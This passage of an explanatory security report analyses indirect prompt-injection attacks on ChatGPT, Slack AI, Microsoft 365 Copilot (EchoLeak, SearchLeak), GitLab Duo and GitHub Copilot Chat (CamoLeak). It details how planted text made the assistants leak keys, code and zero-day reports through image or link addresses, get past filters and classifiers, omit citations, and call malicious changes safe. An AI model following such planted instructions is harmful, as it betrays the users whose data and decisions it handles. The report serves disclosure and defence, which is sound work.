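Neither company has explained why the check let Permiso's images load. OpenAI's crawler may have already recorded the addresses, in which case the check worked as designed, because a fixed public address can't leak a conversation. The other possibility is based on Rehberger's understanding that ChatGPT treats any address in the user's own message as safe for the rest of the session. If Firefox delivers the page as part of that message, a rule meant for links that users type would also cover every link on the page, including those written by strangers.

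The first explanation would be more worrying for phishing, because the check would offer little protection even when it works perfectly. It shows only that an address existed before the conversation, not that its owner is honest. A phishing site is usually public, and its owner can wait for a crawler to visit.

The January post acknowledges that the safeguard doesn't guarantee that a site won't try to "socially engineer" the user, meaning manipulate them into acting against their own interests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) sets out the company's general approach. It compares an agent to a customer service employee whose employer limits the refunds they can give because some callers will inevitably deceive them. OpenAI aims to ensure that dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive information don't happen silently.

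The comparison works well when the harm comes from something the employee does. It is less helpful when the deceived employee passes a fraudster's message on to a customer in the company's name, because a refund limit doesn't prevent that. Similarly, a false warning in a summary can satisfy OpenAI's rule, since no secret leaves the conversation and the user clicks the link deliberately.

### From first report to publication

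Permiso sent its findings to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a platform that companies use to receive reports of security flaws. Its timeline covers thirty days:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 29 | Permiso submits its first report. |
| April 30 | OpenAI replies that the report lacks the detail needed to reproduce the problem. The label is "not reproducible". |
| May 1 | Permiso submits a revised report with fuller steps and screenshots. The label is first "not applicable" and later "duplicate". |
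| May 7 | Permiso asks for further discussion of the phishing, QR codes and tracking. |
| May 29 | Permiso publishes. |

The first report's title claimed cross-site scripting, a serious type of flaw in which an attacker's code runs inside someone else's website. None of the published tests shows this, and the revised title dropped the claim. OpenAI may have had difficulty reproducing the problem because instructions were missing, as it indicated in its reply, or because the attack worked only some of the time. Without a success rate, it isn't possible to tell which explanation is right.

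The last two labels are hard to reconcile. "Duplicate" means that somebody had already reported the same problem, so OpenAI probably knew about it, but the label doesn't show whether OpenAI had accepted the earlier report as a flaw or rejected it. "Not applicable" could mean that OpenAI considers links in summaries to be outside the scope of the address check, but Permiso's timeline gives no reason for the label.

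The public accounts don't include OpenAI's side of the dispute. Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026), a news article from June 1, says the outlet had asked OpenAI for comment but includes no reply. The Hacker News (2026) reports the case alongside several flaws that other companies had fixed in their products, but mentions no fix for this one. Permiso's report doesn't mention one either. OpenAI may have changed the display since then without announcing it.

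### The same fault in Copilot's email summaries

Permiso had disclosed a similar problem in Microsoft Copilot in March 2026. An attacker sent an email containing text that read like instructions to a model. When the recipient asked Copilot to summarise the email, that text could shape the summary. The email's claims again gained credibility because they appeared in the assistant's summary, inside a Microsoft product.

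The weakness isn't limited to ChatGPT, since the two products come from different companies and read different kinds of content. The Copilot case also shows that "don't open suspicious emails" is incomplete advice, because someone unsure about an email may ask for a summary to judge it, and the summary may look more trustworthy than the original.

Permiso argues that web pages expose people more than email does. Email passes through spam filters, attachment controls and link inspection, and companies train their staff to distrust it. A web page avoids all of that because the reader chooses to visit it. But Permiso leaves out that an attacker can send email directly to a chosen person, while a hostile web page has to attract victims who then ask for a summary. Web pages give attackers more places to put an attack, but they don't necessarily make a successful one more likely.

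### Is a tool that can only summarise low-risk?

Help Net Security quotes researchers at Forcepoint, the company behind Sewani's list of injections, as saying that "a browser AI that can only summarize is low-risk", whereas an agent that can send emails, run commands or make payments is a high-impact target.

There is a good case for this. A summariser without other tools can't spend the user's money or delete their files. Permiso's attack steals a password only if the user believes the warning, follows the link and types the password into an unfamiliar site, and the user can stop at any point. By contrast, OpenAI's March post describes an attack on ChatGPT, reported to the company by outside researchers in 2025, in which the user only had to ask for detailed research on the day's emails. When the user made that request, the attack worked in half of the tests. An email posing as routine office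 correspondence told the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system.

The difference can be written as a simple product. Suppose $N$ people use a tool on a hostile page, the model obeys for a share $r$ of them, and a share $c$ of those people then do what the attacker wants. The expected number of victims is

$$V = N \times r \times c$$

The value of $c$ is 1 for an agent that can complete the theft alone, and lower for a summariser, because a person has to cooperate. As an invented example, if the model follows the injected instructions half the time and 2% of readers fall for the warning, an attacker would have to reach 10,000 users of a summariser to get 100 victims, but only 200 users of an agent.

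That factor of fifty supports Forcepoint's argument, but it could be outweighed. Many more people may ask for summaries than let an agent handle their payments, and a popular page can reach many of them. Readers' trust in the assistant also raises $c$. Ahmeti says that people have learned to treat an assistant's answers differently from raw web content. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements, and Permiso tested software rather than readers. Its report therefore gives no way to estimate whether a warning inside ChatGPT deceives twice as many people as the same warning in an email, or hardly any more.

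A user deceived by a summary can also give an attacker permissions that the tool doesn't have. The Hacker News describes WebPromptTrap, an attack on BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent. Hidden instructions in an article made BrowserOS produce a summary that persuaded users to approve an authorisation step. BrowserOS does more than summarise, but the attack relied on the summary to get the user's permission. BrowserOS's makers fixed the flaw in version 0.32.0.

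Forcepoint's ranking is sound for a single successful attack, since an agent can do more damage than a summary and needs less help. "Low-risk" is a stronger claim, and whether it holds depends on what "only summarize" includes. The label fits a tool that prints plain text, though even that tool can repeat a false statement or a fraudster's telephone number. In Permiso's tests, ChatGPT also loaded images from strangers' servers and turned a stranger's web address into a link. Someone checking its permissions could easily overlook both behaviours because they look like formatting.

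## Workplace chat and mail: Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot

In its tests, Permiso didn't extract any of the user's conversation from ChatGPT. An attack on an assistant for workplace chat or mail could expose more, because the assistant searches a company's messages and files for material relevant to each question and puts the results into one context. A colleague's public post can end up there beside a message that the user has shown to nobody.

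Slack AI, the assistant built into the workplace chat service Slack, answered questions about the messages people had posted. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed how one employee could use it to steal another's secrets. PromptArmor sells security monitoring for AI products.

### One question, two channels

In Slack, only a private channel's members can read it, but every member of the workspace (usually everyone in the company) can search and read a public channel without joining it.

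In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user keeps an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker, who has an ordinary account in the same workspace, creates a public channel, invites nobody, and posts a single message. The message names the service and contains instructions to answer a question about its key with an error notice and a link for logging in again, and to put the key itself in the link's address.

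Later the user asks Slack AI for the key. The search adds both messages to the model's context. The model follows the attacker's message and shows the user the error notice and the link. Clicking the link sends the key to the attacker's server, where it appears in the log of visits. The attacker never sees the private channel and doesn't need to know the key, because the model puts it in the link.

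The answer cited only the user's own private channel as its source. The attacker's post wasn't on the first page of search results, so a suspicious user would have struggled to find the cause. In a second demonstration, the user asked about a manager's messages and got an ordinary phishing link. That answer did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor doesn't say how often either attack worked.

### Why no permission was broken

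Each step was something that Slack allowed:

| Step | What allowed it |
|---|---|
| The attacker posts in a new public channel | Members can create public channels |
| Slack AI searches that channel for the user | Members can search public channels they haven't joined |
| Slack AI searches the private channel | The user belongs to it |
| Both messages enter one context | The user may read both |
| The answer includes the key | The key is the user's own |
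| The key goes to an outside server | The user may open links to other sites |

The user's own browser sent the key to someone who had no right to it, without anyone opening a channel that was closed to them.

Slack's rules controlled who could read each message, but not how one message could affect the handling of another. An ordinary chat program doesn't need such a rule, because an unread post in one channel has no effect on other channels. Once a language model reads both the post and a private message, the post can affect what the model does with that message. The attacker couldn't read the private channel, but posting elsewhere gave them some influence over what the model did with its contents.

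Slack could have limited the assistant to channels the user had joined. This would have stopped the attack as PromptArmor performed it, but an attacker could still have posted in a channel the victim had joined, at greater risk of being noticed. The limit would also have made the assistant less useful, since people often search a workspace to find discussions they weren't part of.

### Slack's reply and its patch

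PromptArmor reported the problem on August 14. After two rounds of questions, Slack replied on August 19 that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in PromptArmor's first video had been in a public channel, that all members can search public channels, and that this was "intended behavior."

Slack and PromptArmor agreed that Slack intended the product to search public channels a user hadn't joined. They disagreed about whether a search that works as intended can be part of a vulnerability. Slack's explanation of why the victim could see the attacker's post didn't address PromptArmor's complaint, which was that the victim's key could reach the attacker.

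Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack didn't yet understand the problem. That seems right, although the assistant's unreliable citations may have added to the confusion. In its reply, Slack relied on a citation of a public channel in the video, but the published screenshot of the key theft shows a citation of the private channel.

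PromptArmor published its findings on August 20, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement on August 21, Slack (2024) said that someone with an existing account in the workspace could "phish users for certain data" under "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack didn't explain in the statement what the patch changed. According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, Slack wouldn't directly confirm that it had fixed the flaw PromptArmor described, but its statement mentions a researcher's blog post from the same date as PromptArmor's findings, so there is little doubt that it was the same flaw.

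The attack did need an account and a click. But in a company with thousands of employees, thousands of people have the account.

### Files from outside the company

On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI also began using uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents in its answers. Until then, an attacker had to be able to post in the workspace. PromptArmor thought it very likely that an outsider could now attack by hiding instructions in a PDF that an employee later uploaded, but it had finished testing before the change. SC Media asked Slack's owner, Salesforce, about this possibility and got no answer.

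Slack AI could therefore draw on text written by anyone whose document a member might share, rather than only by members of the workspace. Slack's *Privacy Principles* lists many sources for its AI search answers, including uploaded PDFs and emails, Word and PowerPoint files, transcripts of recorded clips, notes from huddles (Slack's audio calls), and linked documents on Google Drive, SharePoint and OneDrive. A recruiter who uploads a job applicant's CV, for example, adds a stranger's text to these sources.

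Administrators can switch off all file results, or only those from externally hosted files. The narrower setting wouldn't exclude the PDF, because Slack hosts uploaded files itself.

### Link previews remove the click

When someone posts a link in Slack, a small preview of the page usually appears below it. Slack's servers have to fetch the address to make the preview. If a chatbot posts a link and an injection has put private data in the address, the data reaches the attacker as soon as the message appears.

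Rehberger, who reported data theft through ChatGPT's images, explained this risk in August 2024 in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* on Embrace The Red. ("Unfurling" is Slack's word for making a preview.) Willison, who had been writing about prompt injection for two years, said he hadn't thought of the risk before.

Slack's servers request the link preview, so the request doesn't reveal the user's IP address, as loading an image in the user's browser would. But it does reveal whatever the model wrote into the link, which is usually what the attacker wants. Rehberger describes this risk in chatbots that companies build themselves and connect to Slack, whereas PromptArmor's attacks on Slack AI still required the user to click a link.

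Developers can prevent the leak by turning off two preview settings whenever their chatbot posts a message. Slack's current documentation, *Unfurling links in messages*, advises them to consider this for text from a language model. But previews are still on by default, so developers who miss the advice leave their chatbots open to the leak.

The problem had spread beyond Slack by 2026. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an AI agent operated through chat apps, was vulnerable when used with Telegram's default settings. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* lists Discord and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, as also affected. PromptArmor also ran a public page where people could test their own agents. Because they chose what to test, the results identify some unsafe combinations of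 app and agent but can't show how common they are.

PromptArmor wants messaging apps to offer preview settings for individual channels, and it wants agent developers to use them. Both have to act, because the app may not detect that a language model wrote a message, and the developer can't stop a preview unless the app allows it.

### EchoLeak: an email from anyone

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can draw on a user's mailbox, files and Teams chats. Anyone can send email to that mailbox, so an attacker doesn't need an account at the company. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security startup Aim Security, used this to build an attack they named EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack in detail.

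The attacker sent an email with hidden aims but ordinary-looking text. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email, followed its instructions, and put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image. The browser then requested the image. The attack had to get past four protections:

1. Microsoft ran a classifier to detect injections before they reached the model. The researchers wrote the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.

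2. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers. The filter recognised the usual Markdown notation for a link or image but missed a less common one.

3. The Copilot page told browsers to load images only from a list of approved domains. One of these belonged to Teams, and a service there would fetch an outside address for whoever asked. The browser contacted Microsoft, and Microsoft contacted the attacker.

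4. Copilot normally cites the material behind an answer. The email asked its reader not to mention it, giving compliance as the reason, and Copilot left it out.

The second protection failed because a filter missed an unusual notation, and the third because an approved service forwarded requests. Both faults are familiar in web security and have little to do with language models. They mattered here because an outsider had found a way to choose what Copilot wrote.

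Ravia calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack. The user didn't have to open a link or point Copilot at the email, but did have to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve it. He says no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Not using Copilot would have prevented it, but that is impractical advice for a company that has bought it.

In Fortune, Goldman (2025) described EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Willison saw it as less novel, calling it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Stealing data through a web address was indeed an old method, but according to Ravia, earlier attacks either needed the user to direct the chatbot to hostile content or could steal only very restricted data.

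Ravia proposes the name "LLM scope violation" for the underlying fault, in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data from elsewhere in its context. The definition also fits the Slack case, although the untrusted source there was a colleague. It shifts attention from the email's wording to what the email makes the model do. An email that asks its reader to look something up may be innocent, so a classifier that reads only the email would have difficulty detecting an attack. But an outside email that determines what happens to an internal document is suspicious whatever its wording. Aim Security also sold protection against this sort of attack, but the distinction is sensible.

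Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public vulnerability record appeared on June 11. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the record, which rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists both the privileges and the user interaction an attacker needs as "none". Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

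Like EchoLeak, the Copilot phishing attack that Permiso disclosed in 2026 began with an email from outside the company, but it changed the summary the recipient read, whereas EchoLeak sent the company's data out.

### The search has to select the planted text

A hostile message in a mailbox or workspace has no effect unless the assistant's search selects it from among thousands of others. When someone asks for a summary of a web page, by contrast, the page always enters the model's context.

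Many retrieval systems use an embedding model, which converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions, and the system measures how close two of them are by the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose it passes the five closest texts to the language model. With $E(q)$ for the vector of the question and $E(p)$ for that of the planted text, the planted text gets in only if

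$$\cos\big(E(q),E(p)\big) > s_5(q)$$

where $s_5(q)$ is the similarity between the question and the fifth-closest genuine document. A common subject with many good documents sets a high bar. A question about the key for one obscure service probably sets a low one, which may be why PromptArmor's post got in simply by naming the service.

Ravia's team didn't know how Copilot's retrieval worked or what a victim would ask. They sent one long email, written as a guide to many common workplace subjects, and repeated the instructions under each subject. If the system split the email into pieces, each piece could match a different question. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't say how often.

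Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured this step in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, using 100 questions from each of 11 public document collections, which ranged from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each question, they planted one hostile text and checked whether it appeared in the first five results.

Without any adaptation, the hostile text was never retrieved. Putting the question at the front helped, but on a collection of debate arguments the text was still retrieved only about 20% of the time. The researchers then used a program to search for a short prefix, often meaningless to a human, that would bring the text's vector closer to the question's. Prefixes of five to ten tokens gave nearly perfect retrieval on seven of the collections. On the two harder collections they name, prefixes of about 15 tokens usually raised the retrieval rate above 80%. With OpenAI's embedding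 model, finding a prefix cost about 21 cents per question.

The attack tended to succeed when the genuine documents matched the question less closely, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. In the largest collection, the fifth-best match among the genuine documents had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded.

The unadapted text was a general order to answer "Yes" and was unrelated to any of the questions, so it is not very reassuring that the search engine never returned it. PromptArmor's post and Ravia's email were both about the subject of the user's question, as any competent attacker's text would be.

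The optimised prefixes have weaknesses too. The attacker has to guess the question, although rewording it reduced retrieval by less than 10% on most collections, and preparing for several wordings made up the loss. The attacker also needs a good idea of which embedding model the target uses. A prefix made for one small model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's, though prefixes made for OpenAI's worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. The researchers didn't test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or re-rank results with a second model, either of which might rank a strange-looking text lower.

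They also tested complete email assistants on messages from Enron, the collapsed energy company whose staff emails are a standard research collection. The assistants answered ten typical questions, with one planted email for each. In one test the email tried to make the assistant send messages containing a phishing link. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Planted email | Selected | Link sent |
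|---|---|---|
| Starts with the user's question | 56% | 38% |
| Starts with an optimised prefix | 100% | 66% |

Dividing the second column by the first gives the rate once the email had been selected. This is 68% for the repeated question and 66% for the prefix, so the whole improvement came from getting the email selected more often. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the rate after selection fell from 81% with the repeated question to 64% with the prefix, so optimising for the search may sometimes make the text less effective on the model.

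In the other four tests, the repeated question was enough to get the email selected every time. So for this mailbox, an attacker who could guess the question usually didn't need the optimisation.

The paper's headline result comes from a system of several cooperating agents that could run code, where one email made GPT-4o send out private login keys in 80% of runs. When the researchers skipped retrieval and gave the system the hostile text directly, the rate was 58%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so the gap between the two figures is less meaningful than it looks. In a test more relevant to an assistant that only answers questions, the hostile text asked for a fixed reply in place of the real answer. GPT-4o gave that reply at most 16% of the time and GPT-4o-mini at most 4%. However, the Slack attack was far less obvious than this attempt to replace the task.

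### SearchLeak and the protections in 2026

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that didn't have to pass the retrieval step. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how the address of Copilot's enterprise search page could include a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. An attacker could send the victim a link to Microsoft's own site with the instructions already in it. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into the address of an image. Email titles can contain login codes, and Varonis says the same method could reach meeting details and notes, calendars and company files.

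The hostile text replaced the user's question, so it was certain to reach the model. No stored message or meeting transcript contained an injection, but the attack was still indirect in terms of authorship, because the victim wrote none of the hostile text.

Two further faults let the data out. Copilot neutralised dangerous markup only after it had finished writing an answer, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the image request was sent before the protection took effect. Microsoft's list of approved image sources also included Bing, whose image search would fetch any address it received. EchoLeak had relied on a very similar fault in Teams a year earlier. Removing one such service from the list doesn't solve the problem if others on it also forward requests.

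The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and has patched it. Microsoft's notice *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers another leak, which requires no action from customers. Varonis advises sanitising answers as the browser displays them and reviewing every approved domain that fetches URLs supplied by users, which would also have been good advice after EchoLeak.

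Slack's guide to its AI guardrails now lists safety instructions in the prompt, measures to reduce prompt injection when assembling the context, checks on the format of the output, and URL filtering against phishing. The URL filter is the most relevant to the 2024 attack, because without a working link the key would have stayed in the answer. How much it helps depends on which addresses it blocks, since an attacker can register a new site that isn't on any blocklist.

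Slack also promises that AI search will never return anything the user couldn't find with an ordinary search. This protects against the assistant showing users other people's secrets, but it wouldn't have stopped PromptArmor's attack, because the victim was entitled to see everything that Slack AI retrieved.

According to Slack's AI principles, another set of filters checks users' queries for injection attempts before the queries reach the model. In the 2024 attack, the query was an employee's request for their own key.

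## Assistants inside code-hosting sites: GitLab Duo and GitHub Copilot Chat

PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI needed an account in the victim's workspace, but on a public software project, an attacker usually needs only a free account on the site that hosts the code. Two such sites, GitHub (with Copilot Chat) and GitLab (with Duo), have assistants that answer questions about a project's code and the discussion around it.

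A repository holds a project's code and the history of its changes, and can be public or private. On a public repository, strangers can usually open an issue (a bug report or a request), comment on other people's issues, and propose changes to the code (called pull requests on GitHub and merge requests on GitLab). The project's maintainers read the proposals and decide which to accept.

Public projects depend on contributions from strangers, so maintainers can't shut them out the way a company can restrict who joins its chat. Maintainers are also most likely to want an explanation when they don't know the contributor.

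Hostile text is hard to filter out on these sites because programmers constantly write each other instructions about how to install the software, which lines to leave alone and what a reviewer should test. A filter that removed every instruction would also remove much of what the maintainer wanted explained.

The maintainer may also use the same account to work on an employer's private code. Even a public project can have secrets, such as a confidential issue about a security flaw that has no fix yet (a zero-day).

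### The assistant reads with the user's rights

Duo and Copilot Chat work with the user's permissions. If the user can open a private repository, so can the assistant. This lets developers get help with private code, and it stops the assistant from showing them code they aren't allowed to see.

As in Slack, however, an attacker's text can influence what the assistant does with files the attacker can't open. The Slack attack needed one search to find both messages, whereas a code assistant can fetch private material while answering. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, from May 2025, points out that Duo could read a merge request the user wasn't viewing. Text in a public project could therefore direct Duo to a merge request in a private project, which Duo would open with the user's rights.

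The attacker has to know the address of the target merge request, which contains the project's name and a number. The number is easy to guess, but an outsider may not know what a company calls its private projects, so a former employee or contractor is more dangerous than a stranger.

### The 2024 report about links

The pseudonymous researcher joaxcar had reported a similar attack to GitLab in March 2024, in *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (2024). The researcher put instructions for Duo in a comment on a public issue. When the victim asked Duo about the issue, the answer included a harmless-looking link with private text in its address. Clicking the link sent the text to the attacker.

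In one version, the private text was an internal comment, hidden from outsiders, on the same issue. In another, it was a private issue in a different project, and the victim had to ask Duo two questions before the link appeared.

The attack worked about one time in three, by the researcher's rough estimate. If every attempt had an independent one-in-three chance, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

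$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n$$

or about 70% after three attempts and 87% after five. Repeated attempts with the same text aren't really independent, and the victim still has to click. But a maintainer who uses the assistant every day gives an attacker many chances.

joaxcar separated the problem into two parts. Duo treated comments as part of its instructions, which would probably be hard to fix because language models work that way. Duo also created links to any outside site, which would be easy to fix. GitLab could stop displaying links whose visible text hides the address, allow links only to approved sites, or warn users before they leave GitLab. All three measures apply after the model has written its answer, so they don't require a better model.

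### What Legit found in GitLab Duo

Legit Security, which sells software-security tools, reported its findings to GitLab on February 12, 2025. Its researchers first found that Duo followed instructions they put in source code. Duo also followed instructions they hid in the descriptions and comments of merge requests and issues, and in commit messages, the notes that accompany code changes.

Legit says this happens because Duo reads everything on the page, including the comments, in case it helps to explain the code. The attacker therefore doesn't need to own the project or persuade anyone to accept a change.

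The researchers used this to change Duo's answers in three ways. They got it to include a malicious package (ready-made software that programmers add to their own) in the code it suggested. They got it to present a hostile link as safe, which could lead the user to a fake login page. They could also make it describe a malicious merge request to its reviewer as safe.

The researchers then noticed that Duo's answers appeared line by line. To display an answer this way, the interface has to interpret each fragment before the rest arrives. HTML in a code sample, for example, should appear as text, but Duo's interface sometimes treated it as live HTML. Varonis found a similar timing fault in Microsoft's Copilot search a year later.

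GitLab ran the answer through DOMPurify, a widely used program that removes dangerous HTML. By default, DOMPurify blocks most ways of running an attacker's code in the page, but it allows forms, links and images because ordinary pages need them, and the researchers needed only an image for their attack.

For the full demonstration, the researchers hid instructions in the source code of a merge request in a public project. A user who also had access to a private project asked Duo an ordinary question about the public file. Duo fetched code changes from the private project and put them in the address of an image. The user's browser requested the image, which sent the code to the researchers' server. Unlike the 2024 attack, this one didn't require a click.

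Legit says the same method could extract confidential issues, including reports of zero-days. Leaking these reports could do more damage than leaking the code, because an attacker could use them to break into other people's systems before a fix exists.

### What GitLab changed

GitLab's patch stops Duo from displaying images, forms and similar elements that point to sites outside gitlab.com. The demonstrated attack had stopped working by the time Legit published its findings on May 22, 2025. In describing the patch, Legit mentions images and forms but not ordinary links, which joaxcar had used in 2024.

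Accounts differ on the rest of GitLab's response. Legit says GitLab acknowledged the prompt injection as a security issue and fixed it along with the display fault. According to Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft*, GitLab told Legit that steering Duo's answers wasn't a security issue because it didn't directly lead to unauthorised access or code execution. GitLab may have changed its position, but the only fix Legit describes in detail is for the display fault, and within ten days another researcher was again steering Duo through comments.

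### A leak without a link or an image

Maintainers can ask GitLab Duo to review a merge request by mentioning Duo in a comment, and Duo posts the review in the same discussion. In *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request*, which GitLab received on June 1, 2025, rogerace (2025) found that earlier comments by anyone could affect the review's contents.

Merge request discussions often include the address of a confidential issue. Outsiders can see the address but can't open the issue or read its title. In the researcher's test, a comment contained instructions for Duo to look up the issues mentioned in the discussion and include their titles in its review. When an authorised user requested the review, Duo had permission to read the confidential title and posted it where everyone could see it, so the attacker only had to refresh the page to read it.

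GitLab's patch from the spring couldn't have prevented this, because the data never went to an outside site. The attacker also didn't have to guess the name of a private project, because a maintainer had already posted the address.

A quirk in how GitLab displays a certain kind of link hid the comment. The researcher had reported the quirk earlier, and GitLab had closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability. rogerace thought this was fair at the time, because the quirk only hid part of a comment. The quirk became useful to an attacker once a model read the hidden part.

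GitLab (2025) announced a fix on November 12, more than five months after the report. It rated the flaw's severity at 3.5 out of 10 because the attacker needed an account, an authorised user had to take part, and little information was exposed. Tenable's *CVE-2025-6945* (2025) links the fix to rogerace's report. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2867* (2025), a separate flaw in the version of Duo that uses Amazon's Q assistant had also allowed a specially written issue to expose project data.

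### CamoLeak in GitHub Copilot Chat

In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found much the same weakness in GitHub Copilot Chat. *CamoLeak*, which the company published that October, rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10.

Mayraz put instructions in the description of a pull request, and Copilot Chat followed them. He then hid them in an HTML comment, which GitHub officially supports for hiding text. GitHub still notified the repository's owner of the new pull request, but the notification didn't show the hidden text. When Mayraz logged in as a different user and asked Copilot Chat to explain the pull request, the instructions affected that answer too.

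He got Copilot Chat to recommend a malicious package and to put the contents of a private repository into a link, which would leak the data only if the user clicked it. Leaking the data without a click was harder than on GitLab, because GitHub told browsers to load images in its pages only from domains it owned.

Many projects use images from other sites in their README files, and GitHub shows these through an image service called Camo. When someone saves a page with an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with a Camo address that carries a cryptographic signature. Camo fetches the original image only if the signature is valid. A model can't forge a signature, so if it puts a secret in a new image address, Camo won't fetch the image.

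But an attacker can get GitHub to sign image addresses in advance. Mayraz found that the model could reveal private text through its choice of which signed images to display, even if the addresses didn't contain the text. Camo fetched the chosen images from his server, and he could work out the text from the requests. The victim couldn't see the images.

Using this method, Mayraz extracted the description of a zero-day from an issue in a private project. He also got Copilot Chat to search the victim's code for keys to Amazon's cloud service and send out what it found. Because Copilot Chat could search for a general term, the attacker didn't need to know which file contained them. His account gives no success rate for either attack.

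The Microsoft services used in EchoLeak and SearchLeak fetched any address they received, whereas Camo accepted only addresses that GitHub had signed. Checking each address separately didn't prevent the leak, because the combination of requests carried the information. OpenAI approves image addresses that its crawler has already recorded, and this check could in principle have the same weakness.

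### Why GitHub disabled images

GitHub fixed CamoLeak by August 14, 2025. Legit says the fix was to disable images in Copilot Chat completely. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that GitHub told Mayraz it had disallowed the use of Camo to leak sensitive user information.

Neither account gives GitHub's reasons for such a broad change, but a narrower one would have been difficult. GitHub already restricted images to its own domains and checked their signatures, but Mayraz's attack satisfied both rules. A limit on the number of images per answer would have slowed the leak without stopping it. Removing images from the chat stops leaks through images, and users lose little because explanations of code rarely need pictures.

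After a similar report in 2024, GitHub had tried a narrower fix for the version of Copilot Chat in the code editor VS Code by blocking images from untrusted domains. Willison described this change as the remedy for this kind of flaw, and listed ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM as earlier examples of the flaw. CamoLeak got around a similar rule by using a trusted domain, as EchoLeak had.

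Disabling images doesn't stop the model from reading hidden comments or following instructions in them, and it doesn't change what the model can read on the user's behalf. Private text in a link would still leak if the user clicked it, and Legit doesn't report any change to links.

### Two ways of closing the exit

| | GitLab Duo | GitHub Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Legit found or reported it | February 2025 | June 2025 |
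| Fix in place | By May 22, 2025 | August 14, 2025 |
| Where the demonstrated attack hid its text | Source code in a merge request | Pull request description |
| How private data got out | An image on an outside site | Images fetched by GitHub's own service |
| What the fix blocks | Images and forms from outside gitlab.com | All images in the chat |

Both companies blocked the route by which private data leaked. Nothing in the published accounts of the two fixes indicates that either company made its model immune to planted instructions.

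GitHub's fix is more robust against image leaks. GitLab's rule still allows images from its own domain, which is safe only if no gitlab.com address passes information to another site. Legit doesn't report finding such an address, but GitHub's rule about its own domains had also looked safe before CamoLeak.

Developers have good reason to start by blocking the routes by which data can leave, because a rule in the display code works the same way whatever the attacker has written. They can also make attacks less likely to succeed, but they can't test every possible wording to prove that none will.

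If better training reduced the success rate of joaxcar's attack from one in three to one in thirty, an attacker who planted comments in 300 projects, with one maintainer asking about each, could still expect ten successes. If the chat window can't load images, none of the 300 comments can steal data through an image. Developers can check that images are blocked by inspecting the code, without waiting for language models to improve.

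To stop leaks this way, vendors have to find every route by which data can leave, including links that need a click and image services on trusted domains. In rogerace's attack, the data left through Duo's own public review, which GitLab couldn't block without removing the feature.

Another approach is to limit what the assistant can read. Under the rule of thumb David C recommends, an assistant explaining a stranger's pull request could read only what the stranger can read. Neither the private text in Legit's demonstrations nor the confidential issue titles would have entered the context, so they couldn't have leaked by any route.

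That would make the assistant less useful. For example, it couldn't tell a maintainer whether a bug reported in public also affects the company's private code. One compromise would be to require the user's approval whenever an answer about a public page needs private material. This relies on the user reading the request carefully, but it would at least give them a chance to question why a summary of a public merge request needed an unrelated private project.

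### A false explanation needs no exit

An assistant could still give a false explanation even if it had fewer permissions and no way to send data to other sites. For example, a merge request might contain a hidden flaw and a comment that makes Duo call the change safe. The attacker wants the maintainer to accept the code, so Duo only has to give the wrong answer. It doesn't have to read anything private or contact another site.

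Accepting that change could affect far more people than a stolen file, because everyone who installs the next version of the project gets the attacker's code. A malicious package recommended by the assistant can also leak data, even if the chat window has been blocked from doing so. If the developer installs the package, it may run on the developer's own computer, where it can read files and send them out.

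These attacks work only if a person makes a mistake. A careful maintainer will read the code as well as the explanation, and may run tests or look up an unfamiliar package before installing it. Legit's demonstrations show that the assistants gave bad advice, but not how often developers would have followed it. People who ask for an explanation because they don't understand the code are probably the least able to spot a false one.

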